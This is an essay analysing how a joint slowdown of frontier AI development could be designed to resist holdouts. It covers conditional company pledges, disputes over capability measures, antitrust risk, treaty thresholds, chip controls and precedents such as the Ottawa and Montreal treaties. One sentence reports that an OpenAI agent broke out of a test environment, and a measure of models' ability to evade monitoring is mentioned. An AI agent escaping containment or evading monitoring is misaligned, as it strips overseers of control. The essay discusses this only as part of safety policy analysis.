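The two statements from 2025 come from the companies' safety frameworks and have the opposite effect of a promise to slow down. Under them, one careless developer could prevent a joint pause and also lead other companies to weaken their safeguards.

None of these conditions names a particular competitor, so developers can disagree about who has to take part. A developer six months behind the leaders may or may not be "near the frontier". If it counts, it can stop the slowdown by refusing to join. If it doesn't, it can use the slowdown to catch up, and the leaders may then abandon their promises.

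Some commitments don't depend on what competitors do, so competitors can't hold them up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, whatever other companies did. In September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. OpenAI said that this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That competitive disadvantage helps explain why most of the larger promises are conditional.

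### Agreeing on what to measure

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

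They did suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one was not enough for setting a limit. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Perplexity and the closely related pretraining loss measure only the first stage.

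oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists three problems. The measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models, where a lower loss means better prediction:

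| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement banning any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores higher on the index. A ban on models scoring above 140 would have done the opposite.

Suppose one company makes most of its progress in pretraining and another makes most of its progress in reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would mainly slow the first company, and a limit on the index would mainly slow the second. Each could have good technical reasons to think that the measure restraining it was the worse one, so the talks could stall even if both companies were sincere. A company that wanted to stall could make the same arguments, and the others would struggle to tell whether it meant them.

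Computing power is easier to define, but it may be a worse guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many far less. A limit of 10^26 would have missed most of them, including some that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would capture more of the danger but give the companies more to disagree about. They would also need a common test, since each now calculates loss with its own code and outsiders can compare only the trends. Felstead cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If the companies argued for eight months, models could handle tasks about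 four times as long, and the proposed first limit might already be out of date.

### Two agreements that went ahead without everyone

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the others, particularly the one on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

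The others went ahead, and their commitments didn't depend on Meta's signature, so Meta had no veto to trade for better terms. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way, as xAI does for transparency and copyright. The Commission also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. Refusing probably did Meta little immediate harm, because the Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

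The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had no such law behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
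2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no new legal duties. Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the event without signing (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*), therefore faced no legal penalty for staying out, and the six signatories went ahead without them. In December, Reuters reported that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

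Stan also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. Meta evidently did not object to signing safety commitments in general, so it might have signed in Europe if the terms had been better.

Both agreements could work without every developer because an audit of one company is useful even if another company has none. Neither required anyone to slow down. A company that delays a model while a competitor releases one loses customers, so we can learn little from these cases about whether a joint slowdown could work if one company refused to join.

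### The antitrust problem

A slowdown could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including many agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products. Courts might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

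The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between them is much riskier. The companies could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend but would still let one company's failed test restrict another company's products. Binding commitments, shared notices, verification and penalties make a pause believable, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

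Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. Amodei published the first essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with it within hours (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public support is far less than a signed contract, and the claim may fail. But defending an antitrust case can take years, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damages.

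The Associated Press reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because some safety work needs no agreement between companies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. A company can hire an auditor without consulting its competitors. A joint limit on progress is riskier, and in his essay Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

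The uncertainty makes a refusal harder to interpret. A company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against joining, but its managers could also use that advice as an excuse. A waiver would remove the excuse and let willing companies agree, but it would not make an unwilling company join.

### A government can overrule a company

A law could bind even an unwilling company. Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Companies differ from states here because a government can compel a company, much as it can compel a landowner to sell.

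Suppose a company would gain 20 by carrying on while its competitors slowed down. If the law set a penalty of 50 and inspectors had a 60% chance of catching the company, it would expect to lose 30 in penalties, so it would do better to comply. Its competitors would not have to offer it anything.

A company's veto therefore lasts only while its government allows it. The US government has largely allowed it so far, since Trump has told AI companies to police themselves. Trump adviser David Sacks argued that a new regulator would create long approval queues and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026). Some people in the industry want the government to get involved. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers asked Washington to help plan a slowdown. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with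 outside evaluators, a pace for frontier development, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

Companies can lobby against such a law. They may have a fair complaint, because a slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. But companies would have to persuade legislators to block the law, whereas any one of them could block an agreement that required its consent by refusing to join.

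National law works less well when the companies are based in rival countries. Congress can't order a Chinese developer to slow down in China, and Anthropic's condition for a pause includes developers in several countries. If the Chinese government could stop the developer but chose not to, that government would be the real holdout, and the remedy would be a bargain between governments. The EU's AI Act applies to any foreign developer that offers a model in the EU, but a company could give up its European customers and keep training at home. No major Chinese developer was among the roughly two dozen companies that had signed the EU code by August 2025.

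Law also has little power over models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer's consent does little to control such a model, and there is no one to bargain with instead, because thousands of unconnected users have copies. The government could stop cloud companies from hosting the model, but that would not affect people who ran it on their own chips or in another country.

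OpenAI expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier. If one passed an agreed limit, the companies bound by that limit would have a good argument for raising it, since users could already get a more capable model elsewhere.

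## How can an agreement be designed to weaken holdouts?

A government can force an unwilling company to comply, but nobody can force the United States or China. An organiser that needs governments to agree has to rely mostly on the agreement's terms: how many parties it needs, when it pays them, and what happens to those that stay out.

### How many parties should have to join?

Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty. Each country that joins gives up 4 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten join, each has a net gain of 6. But a member that left would keep the 4 units and lose only 1, so without a participation threshold nobody joins.

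Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if eight countries join. Once exactly eight have joined, any member that left would end the treaty and lose its gain of 4, so all eight stay. A ninth country would give up 4 to gain an extra 1, so it doesn't join, and membership stops at eight.

| Threshold | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | Total gain | Chance that enough countries are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
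| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 93% |
| 10 | 6 | No outsiders | 60 | 35% |

The last column assumes that each country has a 10% chance of refusing for its own reasons, such as a hostile parliament. A higher threshold leaves less room for free riders but gives more countries the power to stop the treaty. On these figures, a threshold of eight does best, with an average gain of about 45, compared with 30 for five and 21 for ten.

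Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best threshold for a climate treaty doesn't change much with circumstances. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's chances. One possible reason is that a larger group has more substitutes for a country that refuses. With 20 countries and a threshold of 16, the 93% in the table rises to 96%.

Countries that never intend to sign a treaty may still support a minimum participation threshold. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) explains why, using a game in which countries first choose the threshold and then decide whether to join. In the paper's ten-country example, an outsider gains 8 if the threshold sustains the treaty and nothing if there is no treaty.

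But a threshold below unanimity can still produce holdouts. McEvoy (2009), in *Not it*, points out that when a coalition doesn't need everyone, each party should in theory try to be among the first to opt out, so that the rest bear the cost. With a threshold of eight, the first two countries to opt out gain 8 instead of 4. The agreement then needs all eight remaining countries, so any of them can hold out. Russia gained its veto over the Kyoto Protocol in much the same way, when the United States left.

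In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (1997) raise a more basic problem: if agreement is really voluntary, people can also stay away from the bargaining. This challenges the Coase theorem, according to which people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient agreement. In Dixit and Olson's model, people first decide whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient outcome.

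Staying out is tempting in the ten-country example. Suppose all ten countries decide at the same time and the treaty needs eight signatures to take effect. A country gains by signing only if exactly seven others sign, because with fewer the treaty fails anyway, and with more the country can benefit without signing. If all ten sign with the same probability, signing and staying out are equally attractive only when that probability is about 79%. The treaty then fails about a third of the time, although all ten countries would gain from it. If the treaty needs only five signatures, each country signs about 22% of the time, and the treaty succeeds less than 5% of the time.

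Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that this problem needs at least three players. With two players, every consistent outcome in their model is efficient even if participation is voluntary. This result is an argument for starting an AI agreement with the United States and China and adding other countries later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best precedent for a moderate threshold, because it combines one with intrusive inspections. It needed 65 ratifications, from any states, to take effect. The 65th came in October 1996, before the United States had ratified, and set the starting date at 29 April 1997. If the United States missed that date, it would have no seat on the council overseeing inspections, Americans could not serve as inspectors, and American chemical companies would eventually face trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention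 five days before the date. If the convention had required American ratification, as the test-ban treaty does, the American delay would have stopped it from taking effect for everyone.

For AI, it would make more sense to base the threshold for taking effect on computing power than on the number of countries. Suppose state A has 55% of the world's AI chips, B has 25%, and ten others have 2% each. A threshold of 100% gives all twelve a veto. A threshold of 90% needs A, B and any five of the others, so none of the ten smaller states can stop the agreement alone. A treaty could also take effect in stages. A and B could exchange declarations at once, inspections could begin at 80%, and limits on training at 90%. But a low threshold might bring a training limit into force while a dangerous project remained outside it. If the agreement doesn't work without A or B, no threshold can take away their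 power to block it.

### Making delay unprofitable

When parties sign one after another, a party can gain more by waiting if the organiser has already given the others their concessions. One remedy is a completion clause, under which the organiser releases no concessions until all the required parties have signed or carried out their first obligations. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked partly like this. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out enriched uranium.

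An AI agreement could hold back chip deliveries in the same way. This is harder to do with information, because a state can't take back the locations of its data centres once it has revealed them. The parties should therefore leave such disclosures until last, or exchange them at the same time. A completion clause also makes early signers wait for their benefits, and it doesn't by itself stop each party from bargaining for different terms.

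An equal-terms clause limits the price a holdout can get. Suppose A promises to pay B whatever C gets, and owes both payments only when both have signed. Each extra 1 for C costs A 2, which gives A a good reason to refuse. If C receives p, A keeps 100 − 2p, and the product of their gains is largest when p is 25, so B and C get 25 each and A keeps 50. With five other parties on the same terms, each gets 10 and A still keeps 50, compared with about 3 when it bargains with each in turn. Early signers might prefer to negotiate their own price, so A would have to announce the clause before the talks and keep to it.

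Argentina made a promise like this in 2005, when it asked holders of its defaulted bonds to exchange them for new ones worth much less. If it voluntarily offered holdouts better terms before the end of 2014, it would offer the same terms to the creditors who had already accepted. The promise made it easier to refuse holdouts, and in 2014 the government cited it as a reason not to settle with them. After the promise expired, a new government settled with the holdouts in 2016 on far better terms than the other creditors had received.

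Equal payments also work badly when the parties have different costs. If an agreement is worth 100 to A, and joining costs B 10 and C 60, the agreement is still worth making. But equal payments would have to be at least 60 each, or 120 in total, so A would give up. A could avoid this problem by using the same formula for everyone, covering each party's verified costs and adding an equal amount on top.

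A holdout could also ask for something an equal-terms clause doesn't cover. The European Union's trade deal with Russia was outside the Kyoto Protocol, so such a clause in the protocol would not have prevented it. In an AI agreement, the parties would need to publish side deals on subjects like export controls, and even then they might argue about whether chips for one country were worth as much as tariff cuts for another.

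### Going ahead without the holdout

When a holdout's veto comes from the rules of a forum, the other parties can negotiate somewhere else. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, works by consensus. In May 1996, its parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, although more than 40 states already supported a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), who took part in the later talks for the Red Cross, describe in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* how Canada invited supporters to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

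The organisers also chose who could vote. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, only states that had supported a declaration for a total ban could take part fully, and everyone else was an observer. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide.

The United States took part in the talks and asked for exceptions. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), it wanted to keep an anti-tank system that included anti-personnel mines, to go on using mines in Korea, and to be able to leave the treaty if attacked. Some allies were willing to accept part of this. But African states wanted a ban without exceptions, and they made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew instead of forcing a vote it expected to lose, and the conference never voted on anything.

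Delegates had another reason to refuse. They told Velin that China and Russia would not sign even if the others weakened the text a great deal for the United States. A concession to one holdout is worth less when several others would stay out anyway.

The Ottawa Treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took effect in March 1999. Since then, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty may also have influenced states that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States used the banned mines only once in that time, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. However, the United States supplied some mines to Ukraine in 2024.

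The Ottawa Treaty's weakness is that China, Russia and the United States never joined (Hermon and Siekierski, 2026, *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty*). Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty because of the invasion, and 162 members remain. In December 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use of mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). So the treaty worked for more than 20 years without the major powers, but a war started by one of them led five members to leave.

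A landmine ban can do a lot of good without every country, because a government that stops laying mines protects its own civilians whatever other governments do. It can also work without much verification. Maslen and Herby report that the Red Cross urged governments not to let disputes about verification delay the ban. A halt on advanced AI depends more on verification and on which countries join. If a hundred countries without large data centres banned frontier training, they would be giving up almost nothing, so the ban would have almost no effect.

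The Ottawa approach is better suited to rules on how AI is used. In 2021, Human Rights Watch proposed it for autonomous weapons, through separate talks or the UN General Assembly. A small group of willing states could also build an inspection system and test it on their own data centres. The United States and China would still have to consent to inspections at home, but they could no longer object that the methods were untested.

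### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put pressure on countries that stayed out. It took effect once at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop buying products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members.

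Trade measures like these can reverse the usual advantage of being the last outsider. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out but loses 1 for each trading partner that has joined. It will stay out if four partners have joined, but join if 15 have. Each new member increases the loss from staying out for the rest. The threshold helped because it ensured that members already made up most of the market when the restrictions began.

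The Montreal Protocol weakened holdouts by basing industrialised countries' CFC limits on their consumption in 1986, the year before negotiators finished the text. No country could therefore win a larger allowance by using more CFCs during the talks. An AI agreement could base its allowances on the chips each state had on some past date, so that a state could not gain a larger allowance by building data centres while it held out. This would favour states that already had many chips, and latecomers would object.

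The protocol's members also paid for some of the consent they needed. China and India at first refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to repair it. In 1990, the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They gave it $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million if more countries joined. The additional money was meant mainly for China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both received money under the same rules as other developing countries, so delaying did not get them special terms.

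Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol. It's hard to say how much the trade measures contributed, because companies also found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and members rarely had to carry out the threat.

For AI, the obvious measure is to restrict holdouts' access to chips. Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024) proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield argues that suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear export controls. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The MIRI draft would similarly deny chips to states outside the halt.

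The more a country depends on imported chips, the stronger this pressure is. It could help bring a small state with AI ambitions into the agreement, but China would feel it less as its own chip factories improved. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for chip controls would be much weaker if developers came to need far less computing power.

### Could anyone compel a state?

In land law, a government can take a holdout's property at a price set by a court. Miceli and Segerson show that the threat of this alone ends the delay, because an owner who waits gets only the market value.

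However, the owners may be underpaid. Suppose two plots have a market value of 10 each, but each is worth 16 to its owner, perhaps because the owner has lived there for decades. Delay would cost the developer 3, and taking the plots by law would cost 1.5 per plot. If the developer and the two owners agree now, they save 6 in total and split it equally, so each owner gets 12, which is more than a court would award but 4 less than the plot is worth to its owner.

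The developer may also go ahead with a project that isn't worth building. If the finished project is worth 28, the developer pays 24 and gains 4, while the owners lose 8 in total. Without the threat, the owners would have refused to sell for less than 32 and the project would have stopped. Miceli and Segerson therefore recommend limiting compulsory purchase to large projects where holdouts are a serious risk.

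A state's reasons for refusing AI inspections may be even harder to value in money than an owner's attachment to a house. An outside body might count only the cost of admitting inspectors and ignore the military secrecy the state would lose. It could then push the state into an agreement that did more harm than good.

No obvious body exists to impose an agreement on states that refuse it. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it can impose duties on every UN member without asking for each one's consent. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its resolutions. The Council could therefore bind a small country that refused to admit inspectors, but not China or the United States, the two states that matter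 most to an AI agreement. The International Court of Justice couldn't impose an agreement either, because it can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

A coalition of chip suppliers has more practical power than either. It can reasonably claim the right to decide what its members sell, but it has a much weaker claim to judge what a fair agreement would be, because its members would profit from strict limits on their competitors. Suppliers that used chip controls to enforce an agreement would have more legitimacy if an independent panel decided whether a country had met the conditions.

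### Agreeing in advance to accept a vote

Creditors have found a way to bind a minority without an outside authority. When a government can't repay its bonds, most of its creditors may prefer a reduced payment to a long default. But each would do better by demanding full payment while the others accept the reduction.

Holding out proved profitable for some of Argentina's creditors. Argentina defaulted on roughly $80 billion of bonds in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93% had accepted new bonds. Several investment funds that had bought old bonds cheaply sued in New York for full payment. In 2012, a judge ordered Argentina not to pay the creditors who had accepted new bonds unless it also paid the funds in full. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the funds two years later. One fund, NML Capital, received about $2.3 billion for bonds with a face value of about $617 million.

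A *collective action clause* prevents this by letting a large majority of bondholders, usually 75%, accept new terms on behalf of everyone. Investors agree to this voting rule in advance by buying the bond. Bonds under New York law began to include these clauses regularly in 2003, after Argentina's default but before the court's order.

Under the early clauses, the holders of each bond issue voted separately, so a fund needed to buy only a little over 100 million of a 400 million issue to block the vote. In 2012, holdouts blocked the new terms in about half of Greece's bond issues under foreign law, and Greece paid them in full. In 2014, after the Argentine litigation, an association of bond dealers and investors published a stronger clause that allowed a single vote across all issues. If the issues add up to 20 billion, a fund needs more than 5 billion to block that vote. Argentina restructured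 its debts again in 2020, and this time collective action clauses raised the share of bonds covered from about 93% to 99%.

Two limits protect the minority. In a single vote across all issues, the government has to make every bondholder the same offer, so the majority can't vote itself a better deal. The government also can't vote with bonds it controls.

States sometimes accept similar rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, if that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision also binds members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In practice, members have adopted the tighter schedules by consensus, perhaps partly because they all know a vote is possible.

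An AI agreement could use a similar rule to lower its compute limits as algorithms improve. A single member could then no longer block every revision until the old limit became useless. But unlike a bondholder, an outvoted state can withdraw from the agreement, so the vote binds it in practice only if leaving would be worse for it than obeying. A vote also can't settle a dispute between two states when the agreement needs both. The United States and China might accept a vote on the technical definition of a training run, but neither is likely to let other countries outvote it on inspections of military sites.

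### Would these tools let strong states override weak ones?

Most of these tools work best against countries with little power. Cutting off chip supplies hurts a country that has to import chips, but not the countries that supply them. The Security Council can give orders to Bangladesh but not to the United States. A group of rich states could write an AI agreement that preserved their lead, call everyone else a holdout and use chip controls to make them sign.

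The United States and the European Union did something similar in trade when the World Trade Organization began in 1995. They joined it and left the older trade agreement, which ended their obligations under it to countries that stayed behind. Developing countries that refused the new package, including its rules on patents, risked losing access to the two largest markets.

A veto doesn't reliably protect the weak. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) mentions that the World Trade Organization missed a deadline in December 2002 because one member prevented consensus. That member, the United States, blocked a decision that would have helped poor countries import cheap copies of patented medicines. At the Oslo landmine talks, by contrast, the voting rule helped African countries with serious mine problems refuse exceptions for the most powerful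 state there.

Countries outside an AI agreement also have a stake in whether it succeeds. If a reckless project can cause a global catastrophe, the state that hosts it is imposing a risk on everyone else without their consent. This can justify some pressure, but not whatever terms stronger states prefer, and those states may exaggerate the risk. How fair a tool is therefore depends a lot on the safeguards that come with it.

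First, a state that accepts limits under pressure should receive at least enough compensation to cover its losses, and the states applying the pressure should not set the amount alone. The Montreal Protocol's fund has a committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries. A similar committee for AI could pay for inspections and provide access to computing power for medicine or research. It should lean towards generous compensation, because in Miceli and Segerson's analysis, landowners lose out when a court ignores what their land is worth to them.

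The pressure should also be narrow. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members only in CFCs and some related products, and they could exempt a non-member that had shown it met the limits. An AI coalition could likewise sell chips to a country that accepted equivalent inspections without signing the treaty. That would show that the coalition cared more about the risk than about the signature, and it would give a government that disliked the treaty's politics a way to comply.

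Chip restrictions should expire unless an independent review finds that they are still necessary. Otherwise, the stronger states could use them to keep up the pressure long after the danger had passed. The limits on dangerous training should stay in force by default, because if they also needed renewal, a single holdout could block it and wait for them to lapse.

Members also need a way to leave, or they will hesitate to be bound by votes they might lose. The Ottawa treaty lets a member leave after six months' notice, but not while it is fighting a war. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply. A strict exit rule can therefore lead a frightened government to break the treaty instead of leaving it openly. An AI agreement should require enough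 notice for other members to respond, and a departing state should lose access to any chips it received for joining, so that it can't join, collect the chips and then leave with them.
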